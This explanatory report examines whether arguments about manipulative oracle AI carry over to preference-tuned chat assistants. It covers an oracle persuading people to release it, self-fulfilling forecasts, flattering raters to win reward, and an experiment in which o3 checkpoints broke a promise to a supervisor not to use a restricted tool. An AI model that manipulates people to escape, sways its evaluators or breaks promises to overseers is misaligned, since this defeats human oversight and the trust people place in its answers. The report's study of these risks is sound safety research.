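# Limited optimization in preference tuning and the optimal-policy assumption in arguments about oracle AI

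## Oracles, pretrained models and preference tuning

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only actions are answers to questions, so it affects the world only when someone reads an answer and acts on it. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Arguments for the danger usually assume an oracle that gives whichever answer scores highest on its objective. Chat assistants also answer questions, but developers make them by taking a model that has learned to predict text and pushing it a limited distance toward answers that people prefer. It is unclear how much of the older reasoning applies to them.

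### Why people proposed oracles

The usual case for oracle AI, repeated in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017), is that an oracle can influence the world only through its user and might in the meantime help researchers with the hard problems of building safe independent agents. Bostrom gave a more practical reason in the mailing-list message *Re: Passive AI*. A wise asker could put questions whose answers make the later steps safer, and it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few such questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly world-transforming AI. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), essentially any artificial general intelligence becomes an oracle once its builders restrict how it interacts with the world.

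An oracle that can affect the world only through its answers can still influence people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume this kind of perfect box in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and ask what the oracle would answer. In their model, the oracle has just heard a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode. At least one, *e*, eventually leads people to release the oracle, and release carries the maximum possible reward, strictly more than any other outcome. An oracle that maximizes reward therefore picks *e*. Armstrong and O'Rourke say they are assuming the worst, on the grounds that a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones.

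An oracle that does not want to escape can also affect the outcomes it predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the problem of performative prediction, where a forecast changes the probability of the outcome. For instance, a trusted forecast of a bank run could help start one.

### From text prediction to answers

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) so that it assigns high probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The developer DeepSeek reports a corpus of 45 trillion tokens, including images, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

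Pretraining produces a model that is good at continuing documents, which is not the same as answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with updates into September 2026) gives an example in which two models are prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

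Supervised fine-tuning starts that change. Developers keep the next-token objective but apply it to examples of questions with good answers, training the model to predict only the answer's tokens. The updates are smaller than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, Lambert gives a peak learning rate (which scales the size of each update) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning, a thirtyfold reduction.

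From here on, this report treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes the model this way, but it uses "oracle" in an unrelated sense, for the judge who compares answers. Preference tuning starts from a policy called the reference model, π_ref, which is usually the fine-tuned model.

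### Comparisons and the reward model

Fine-tuning requires someone to write a good answer, while preference tuning requires only a judgment, which can come from a person or another AI, of which of two answers is better. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate or safer.

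Suppose a medical question has two candidate answers. Answer A is longer and includes an important caveat; answer B is short and omits it. To turn many such comparisons into a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often a judge prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

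If the rewards are equal, judges should choose A 50 percent of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they should choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 percent.

The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output with a single number, and train it on the comparisons so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. For each pair, the loss is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). With a score gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the model ranks the pair correctly and 2.13 if it ranks the pair incorrectly, so misranked pairs have the most influence on training.

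The formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes nothing, so a raw score doesn't measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms. The choice of A also doesn't show how much the rater valued the caveat, or how the same rater would compare two longer answers. Zhao argues that the reward model has to infer this from other comparisons, and that the inference is underdetermined where data are sparse. Researchers therefore call the number that training optimizes the "proxy reward" and use "gold reward" for a score that represents what people actually want.

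### Reinforcement learning with a price on movement

Once developers have a reward model, they can use reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a policy by trying actions and scoring the results. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is the central stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, used little data by today's standards. Lambert gives figures of roughly 10,000 example answers for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

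Unlike the escape model, standard RLHF treats a whole answer as one action, gives it one score, and does not use it to determine the next prompt. What a user might later do because of the answer counts only to the extent that the reward model scores the text more highly for it.

Because the reward model is only a proxy, developers usually also charge the policy for moving. The charge depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

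KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over answers y of π(y) × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If the reference model gives each of the two medical answers half the time and tuning raises A to 90 percent, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. If the tuned model always gives A, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. If it sometimes gives an answer that the reference model never gives, the divergence is infinite. Swapping the two distributions in the formula changes the result, which becomes 0.511 nats in the 90 percent case.

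The penalized objective puts the pieces together. Training looks for the policy that makes this as large as possible, on average over prompts:

expected reward of answers drawn from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expected reward term pushes the policy toward answers the reward model scores highly, while the KL term grows as the policy departs from the reference model. The penalty weight β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of departure, so a smaller β means stronger optimization pressure. According to Zhao, the penalty is useful because it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, and because it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few odd answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

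The two-answer case is small enough to work through. Let A have reward 1 and B reward 0.

| How often the policy gives A | KL (nats) | Expected reward | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference model) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.90 | 0.716 | 0.863 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.653 | 0.931 |

At β = 0.5, the policy does best by giving the better answer, A, about 88 percent of the time. Always giving A is worse than giving it 90 percent of the time, because the added penalty for moving further from the starting model exceeds the added reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty is small enough that the policy does best by giving A almost always.

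### Two other routes

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It can do this because the penalized objective has an exact solution, which lets one calculate the reward that a policy implies. For each pair of answers, DPO takes the tuned model's log odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one and subtracts the reference model's. It multiplies the difference by β and uses the result as the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with smaller updates as the gap grows. As *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, DPO generates no new answers during this training, so it takes less computation than PPO.

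In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This doesn't change the model's weights. Setting n = 1 gives the same output distribution as the reference model, and increasing n adds optimization pressure. In rejection sampling, a related method, developers use the high-scoring answers for another round of supervised fine-tuning.

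### How developers tune assistants now

Current practice has added a good deal to the classical recipe above. According to Lambert, preference tuning is now one of three parts of post-training. It comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking the answer (to a mathematics problem, say) rather than from a model of human preferences. DeepSeek R1, released in 2025, used both kinds of reward. Its training began with more than 100,000 samples of worked reasoning, followed by a long stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, fine-tuning on about 800,000 filtered samples, and a final stage that mixed checkable problems with preference reward models. The reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model.

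By 2026 several developers were training specialist models in separate domains and then merging their skills into one final model. They did this through on-policy distillation, in which the final model generates text and learns from the specialists on that text. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation the standard paradigm, and says that its own changes are to the data and the tasks.

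Developers differ in whether and how they use a KL penalty. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty toward a frozen copy of the base model, the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. The developers tried weights of 0.02 and 0.1 and used 0.1 for their main candidates. They applied the penalty during supervised fine-tuning and measured it on the tokens of the example answers, so it is related to the penalty in the objective above but not identical to it. Other training recipes omit the penalty. The details are mostly unknown for the leading closed models because their developers have not published full recipes.

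The amount of optimization in post-training varies by recipe. Lambert describes a view that post-training only draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. Lambert thinks this view will probably hold for light recipes but not for the compute-intensive ones at the frontier, where reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of post-training.

### The maximum and the stopping point

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle gives answer *e* because *e* has the highest reward, regardless of how likely the system was to give *e* before it was optimized. This is the optimal-policy assumption, the premise that the system gives whichever available answer has the highest expected score. Preference tuning departs from it in two ways. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective can earn less than the maximum reward, as in the table. Training also only approximates that policy, because nobody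 can enumerate every possible answer.

There is still reason for concern. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) object to RLHF because it rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences, which they think selects for outputs that steer the world over plain honest answers. Their alternative is a modern oracle, a predictor whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. If they are right about RLHF, it pushes a chat assistant in the direction that writers on oracle AI feared, but that doesn't establish how far a given amount of training will move the model. Some conclusions about oracles may depend only on the direction. For example, if flattering the rater gets more reward than correcting the rater, it does so at every β. Other conclusions, such as that the system will give the most manipulative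 answer available, seem to require that it fully maximize reward.

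## What oracle arguments assume about the answerer

The argument that an oracle will manipulate people usually needs four premises:

1. The answer affects the world, or the person or program that judges it.
2. The score depends on whatever the answer affects.
3. Some available answer gains more through this effect than any honest answer can score.
4. The oracle gives the answer with the highest expected score.

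It follows that the oracle gives an influencing answer, one that scores well because of its effect on people or on the evaluator rather than because it is correct or useful. Premises 1 to 3 describe the task, and someone could check them without knowing how the oracle was built. Only premise 4, the optimal-policy assumption, is about the oracle itself. Without it, the other premises still imply that an influencing answer would get the top score, but not that the oracle will give it.

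Armstrong and O'Rourke's escape model, in which answer *e* leads to release and the maximum reward, includes all four premises. They conclude that "any intelligent Oracle" in this position will choose *e*. Here, "intelligent" means both working out that *e* leads to release and giving whichever answer brings the most reward. Combining the two causes no problems in a model with one decision and known rewards. A chat assistant, however, gets much of its knowledge of people from pretraining and its tendency to seek reward from later tuning, so it could know a lot about people but have little tendency to seek reward, or the reverse.

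### A forecast that changes the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a less dramatic example, with numbers. An oracle forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies, and investors and customers read the forecasts. A published forecast partly confirms itself:

realized profit = 0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast

The undisturbed profit is what the company would earn if nobody saw a forecast. Suppose it is 6. Publishing a forecast of 6 yields a profit of 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. Publishing 7.8 instead yields 8.88, and publishing 8.88 yields about 9.53. The forecasts are approaching 10.5, the solution to x = 4.2 + 0.6x. This is the self-consistent forecast, or fixed point, which is still correct after people have read it.

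If training scores the oracle on realized profit and subtracts the squared error, a forecast of 6 loses 3.24 points and a forecast of 10.5 loses none. A maximizer therefore forecasts 10.5, which is accurate, but publishing the forecast causes 4.5 of that profit. Whether 10.5 is the honest answer depends on whether the user wanted to know what profit will be after publication or what it would have been without it.

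*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a more damaging example of the same structure, in which an oracle predicts that a stock will be worth nothing in a week. If people trust the oracle enough, the company goes bankrupt and the oracle receives full reward for accuracy.

The outcome also depends on details of the score that would normally be harmless. A proper scoring rule is one that a forecaster maximizes by reporting the true expected value, provided the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Negative squared error is proper. So is 2 × forecast × outcome − forecast². The two rules differ only by the square of the outcome, which a forecaster without influence can't change, so they give such a forecaster the same incentives. In the profit example they come apart:

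| Forecast | Realized profit | Negative squared error | Alternative rule | Negative squared error if nobody reads the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 | 57.6 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 110.25 | −20.25 |
| 20 | 16.2 | −14.44 | 248 | −196 |

Under the alternative rule, the score keeps rising with the forecast, so a maximizer would give the largest number it could. The forecast of 20 is wrong by 3.8 but still scores higher than the accurate one.

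### Two designs that keep the maximizer

The last column of the table shows the counterfactual oracle, the main design that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system records the answer, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. In all other episodes people read the answer, but the oracle gets zero reward whatever it says. Its best answer is then the expected profit given that nobody reads the forecast, which is 6. Answer *e* gains the oracle nothing, because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody can read the answer and act on it.

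To test the design, they trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, only on the erased episodes. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because under their formula, publishing a forecast equal to the undisturbed profit always makes the actual profit 30 percent higher than the forecast.

Heitzig (2026) objects to this kind of question in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Someone who has read the answer is no longer in the world where nobody reads it, so if people's beliefs affect the outcome, the answer describes the wrong world. An investor who wants to know next year's actual profit could reasonably object to a forecast of 6. The objection is weaker for questions about risk. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good warning is one that people make false by acting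 on it. A counterfactual oracle can give such a warning because it forecasts what would happen if nobody heard it.

The design also depends on the hidden answer staying hidden. Users who lose an answer to an erasure will want to ask again, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that they mustn't put the same question to a second oracle. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, extend the worry to two companies that each run a counterfactual oracle. Each oracle forecasts what will happen if its own answer is hidden but people can see the other's. Suppose investors react to either forecast as the profit formula describes. Each oracle then does best by forecasting 4.2 + 0.6 × the other's forecast, and both conditions hold only when both forecasts are 10.5. The forecasts are again self-fulfilling, although neither oracle gains anything from the influence of its own answer.

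Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that its operators think are safe. A list of company names, for example, is unlikely to include one that would persuade people to release the oracle. But people read the answer before the oracle gets its reward, so a stock may rise because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

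Oracle arguments also require the reward to depend on one answer at a time. Suppose operators trust any message of up to five bits, and they split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles that each supply five bits. If the operators can check only the combined answer, each oracle can contribute half of a ten-bit message that nobody has judged safe.

The counterfactual design targets premise 2 by cutting the link between influence and reward, and the low-bandwidth design targets premise 3 by removing the dangerous answers. In both designs, the answerer is still a maximizer.

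### Incentives over all optimal policies

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general definition of what the oracle stands to gain from influence. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and which mark one variable as the system's decision D and others as its utility U (its score). In a given context, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for all optimal policies π*,

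expected U when X responds as if the decision had been d ≠ expected U

for some alternative decision d. Everything other than X's response stays as it is under π*. The comparison isolates what the system gains through X from what it gains in other ways.

In the profit example, the optimal forecast under squared error on realized profit is 10.5. If 10.5 remains the forecast on record but investors behave as if they had read 6, profit is 7.8 and the score falls from 0 to −7.29, so there is an incentive to control profit. The same swap does not change the counterfactual oracle's reward, because investors read neither number in erased episodes and the reward is always zero in the others.

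Under the simpler graphical test, a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Such a path corresponds to premises 1 and 2, that the answer can affect X and that X can affect the score. It doesn't establish premise 3. "Admits" means that some numbers consistent with the diagram produce an incentive, and even with those numbers an honest answer might score best.

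Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strength of different incentives. This matters little for a maximizer, which picks the better of two answers whether its advantage is 0.001 or 100. Under a KL penalty, however, the size of the advantage affects how far the policy shifts. In the earlier two-answer example with β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 raised the probability of the better answer from 50 percent to 88 percent, while a gap of 0.001 would raise it to only 50.05 percent.

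One of their examples is close to preference tuning. A recommender chooses posts, the posts change a user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. If the system is rewarded for clicks, it has an incentive to control opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, so that changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward.

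A fixed reward model is similar, because what a user does after reading an answer doesn't affect the score. But the remedy works only if the click model predicts what the original user would click, without absorbing the effects of earlier posts on that user's opinions. A reward model trained on the judgments of raters whom the answers had flattered or misled would fail the equivalent condition, because its scores would already reflect that influence.

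The phrase "all optimal policies" builds premise 4 into the definition. An incentive exists only if every optimal policy gains something through X, and suboptimal policies are not considered. The definition therefore describes the objective and leaves open whether a trained model acts on the incentive.

### When the best-scoring forecast is false

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that a maximizer generally won't report an event's actual probability when the report affects that probability. In their model, an expert, human or AI, reports a probability p, and the event then has probability f(p) because people react to the report. They call the report honest if p = f(p).

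A proper score rises with both the accuracy of the forecast and the predictability of the event. If the forecast moves slightly toward certainty from a fixed point other than 50 percent, the loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the move, while the gain from a more predictable event grows in proportion to the move. A small enough move therefore raises the score.

Suppose the fixed point is 60 percent and each one-point change in the forecast shifts the actual probability by a quarter of a point. Under the quadratic rule, the score is twice the probability given to whatever happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. Forecasting 60 percent gives an average score of 0.52. Forecasting 65 percent makes the actual probability 61.25 percent and gives the highest possible average score, 0.5225. A forecaster that maximizes its average score therefore gives a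 forecast that is off by 3.75 points to raise that score by 0.0025.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability gets the highest expected score when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is not honest, even when there is a single fixed point and people's reactions dampen the forecast's effect. They also show that if the function from forecasts to resulting probabilities is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never honest. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.100 from the resulting probabilities.

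Special scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small when there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, but no rule can do this with three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, which would probably make them impractical for training.

Their bank-run example has several fixed points. The probability of a run after a forecast p is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each come true. The quadratic rule gives these expected scores:

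| Forecast of a run | Actual probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The best-scoring forecast is that the run is certain. This forecast is false, and it makes a run very likely even though an honest forecast of 10 percent was available. Under the logarithmic rule, which corresponds to the loss used in pretraining, the penalty for false certainty is unlimited, but a run is still likely. The best forecast under that rule is about 97 percent, which makes the actual probability about 94 percent.

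These results are about forecasts chosen with their own effect taken into account, but Oesterheld and colleagues also consider training that ignores this effect. In repeated risk minimization, each round finds the best forecast for the outcomes that the previous forecast produced, treating those outcomes as fixed. In the profit example, this gives forecasts of 6, then 7.8, then 8.88, approaching 10.5. The forecasts approach 10.5 even under the alternative rule, where a maximizer's forecast would rise without limit. In the bank example, the process settles at 10 percent if it starts below 60 percent and at 90 percent if it starts above.

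The same score and the same bank can produce a forecast of certain ruin or a forecast of 10 percent, depending on how training uses the score. More training of the same kind would not turn the system that forecasts 10 percent into the one that forecasts ruin. The 10 percent system still makes a self-fulfilling forecast, which depends on its starting point, but it doesn't search for the forecast whose consequences would give it the best score.

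### Why the authors assume the worst

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case because nobody knows how capable AI will become or how easily answers can manipulate people. They conclude that their designs work at every level of capability, from weak predictors to potential superintelligences.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give a different reason for assuming perfect rationality throughout their work. They call the assumption "almost always unrealistic", but defend it on the grounds that rational behavior is an important limit point of increasing intelligence and gives a clue to what a system strives toward.

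Assuming the worst is most useful for finding safe designs when the safety proof doesn't depend on how the oracle chooses its answers. If every answer on a low-bandwidth oracle's list is harmless, the oracle is harmless whether it maximizes, guesses or malfunctions. The counterfactual design gives a weaker guarantee, because it removes any benefit from giving *e* but still lets the oracle give it. A perfect maximizer has no reason to do so, but a half-trained system that had learned persuasive habits from human text might still give *e* in an episode where people read the answer. Inferring that a design is safe for a weaker optimizer because it is safe for a perfect one therefore requires assuming that the weaker one doesn't make dangerous mistakes of its own.

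Bengio and colleagues treat incomplete training as a separate problem. They prove that a predictor at the exact minimum of its training loss, where it matches its target, is safe to deploy if the target passes their safety check. They then ask whether training could produce dangerous predictors before reaching that minimum. They bound the probability of a dangerous predictor at any step by C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of loss before training favors some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share.

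They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. Both arguments are plausible for their design but would need testing in a real system. The second argument doesn't apply to RLHF if, as they argue, RLHF rewards answers for their effects on evaluators.

Even a perfect training score may not determine whether an oracle uses its influence. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, where its predictions could not have affected the outcomes. An oracle that accounts for its own influence and one that ignores it fit such data equally well, and Rubi and Johannes think it is unclear which one training would produce. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained this way to keep acting as if its answers had no effect, even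 after deployment makes that false. Both positions are compatible with a system that is optimal on its training data, so premise 4 supports the argument only if "optimal" means optimal in deployment.

The worst case is a poor guide to how often a weaker system will give an influencing answer. Take best-of-n sampling with n = 100, and suppose the reference model gives *e* once in a million answers. Even if *e* always scores highest, the system will return it for only about one question in 10,000, because *e* will rarely be among the 100 samples. If the highest-scoring answer is instead flattery that the reference model gives one time in 20, the system will return it more than 99 percent of the time. A perfect maximizer would return the highest-scoring answer every time in both cases.

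## An incentive in the objective and a disposition in the model

Suppose a chat assistant never gives the self-fulfilling profit forecast that a maximizing oracle would give. Its training may never have rewarded such forecasts, so the incentive is missing and even a perfect maximizer of the same score would have no reason to give them. Or training may have created the incentive by rewarding them, but the model never learned the disposition, a tendency to act on that incentive.

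The two explanations lead to different expectations about stronger training. If the score rewards self-fulfilling forecasts, the assistant may be safe only while its training stays weak. Otherwise, optimizing the score harder gives no reason to expect more of these forecasts.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish whether an incentive for a behavior is present, revealed or pursued. The incentive is present if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, memorizing the test questions would raise a model's test score, so that incentive is present, but developers hide it by keeping the test away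 from the learner. The behavior can still occur by accident when the incentive is hidden.

### The path from answer to reward

In standard RLHF, the reward reaches the model by a short path:

prompt → answer → reward model's score → change in the weights

What readers do with an answer does not affect its score. The score does depend on raters' opinions, because the reward model predicts which answers they would prefer.

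An assistant that forecasts a profit of 10.5 therefore gains nothing when investors react and profit rises to 10.5. It does gain if the forecast sounds convincing. If raters preferred confident forecasts, the reward model will give confidence a higher score, whatever the company later earns. Preference tuning thus directly rewards influence on the judge, but it doesn't reward self-fulfilling forecasts unless outcomes enter the score. Small changes in the training setup can change this:

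| What determines the score | Does swaying the judge raise it? | Does changing later events raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward model reads the answer | Yes, if it learned from raters whom similar answers had swayed | No |
| A person rates the answer immediately | Yes | No |
| A person rates the answer after acting on it | Yes | Yes, through what happens to that person |
| The outcome of an event that was over before training | No | No |
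| The outcome of an event that readers can still affect | No | Yes |

Developers can repeat the tuning by asking raters to compare the tuned model's answers and then training a new reward model on the results. Answers from one round could then change the raters' tastes and make high scores easier to get in the next. Krueger and colleagues raise this possibility for human feedback in general, since a learner could improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Within each round, however, the algorithm credits an answer only with its current score. An incentive to change raters' tastes therefore exists across rounds, but it is probably hidden from the learner.

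### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Even when the score contains an incentive, a model trained on that score need not have the goal of scoring well. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes this argument about policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the weights change after each sampled answer y by

step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of ln π(y | x)

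The baseline is roughly the usual reward for the prompt, so the update makes answers that score above it more likely and those below it less likely. Reward only scales the update, which strengthens the computations that produced y. Those computations may have had nothing to do with reward.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the computations for recognizing and grasping trash. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reinforcement, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to press the button. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. Turner doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents in general.

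Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing a model that optimizes reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that optimize it. Training also selects for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for reaching the goal.

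Theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge to an optimal policy, but Turner thinks their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. This point applies to Armstrong and O'Rourke's escape answer *e*, because if a model never gives *e* during training, no reward for *e* can strengthen its tendency to give that answer.

The argument does less to rule out influence on the judge. A model can flatter raters without representing reward at all, because flattering answers scored well in training and so became more likely, as Turner's account of reinforcement predicts. The argument makes it seem less likely that a model would work out a new way to sway the judge in order to score well.

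### Models that work out what the grader wants

Turner notes that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way the essay doesn't analyze. This gap is important for chat assistants because a language model has probably been trained on text about reward models, graders and RLHF, whereas the robot begins with no concept of reward. The language model may already be able to compute which answer a grader would prefer, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that computation like any other.

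Turner also acknowledges that a broad mix of tasks could favor attention to reward, because predicting the grader helps on every task, while a trick for solving mazes helps only with mazes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning.

This is hard to test by watching a model do well in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their grader and measured whether behavior changed.

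They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented news articles, memos, textbooks and other documents, about 20 million tokens per copy. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards some behavior and that users or company leaders prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Because the grader and the other party always disagree, comparing the copies' behavior shows whether the model tends to follow the grader or the other party.

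Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints, saved versions from partway through training, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but can't complete its task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, models also sided with the grader increasingly often on matters of style, such as the choice of quotation marks, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

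This is good evidence that a disposition to follow the score can grow during training. It doesn't show that the models were reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because the test doesn't distinguish valuing the grader's approval as an end from using it as a means to something else. In the promise test, the grader's preferred behavior was also to complete the task. In one transcript that comes closer to Turner's definition, a user asked for an odd number, stray metadata described a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked their transcripts.

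The run also differs from preference tuning, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. They suggest that a model might satisfy users out of habit in ordinary chat but reason about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training environments. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning can make a policy pursue a displayed payoff in new domains even when that means doing worse on the real task, but a chat assistant usually isn't shown a payoff.

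### Same score, different training method

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests in which a learner can do better by changing its own future data. In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round, so the learner can predict it perfectly. The distorted prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. A learner that does this resembles an oracle that distorts a forecast to make the world easier to predict.

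The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to count only the current reward. The intended behavior is therefore to defect, and an agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

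Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests, but learners often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations and frequent replacement. This method runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. The score and the basic learning rule had not changed, but selection between learners could favor behavior whose benefits arrived too late to affect any single update.

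Failures occurred even when replacement followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so tends to receive the benefit. They found the same effect without any selection between learners in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. These failures required a special starting point, and without one the agent always learned to defect.

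Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented the failures by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This remedy didn't work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Population-based training improved accuracy and changed the users faster than ordinary training did. When learners of similar accuracy are compared, it caused larger shifts in the users only for learners with accuracy above 60 percent, and smaller shifts for weak ones. The simulation makes users drift whatever the training method, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real platform.

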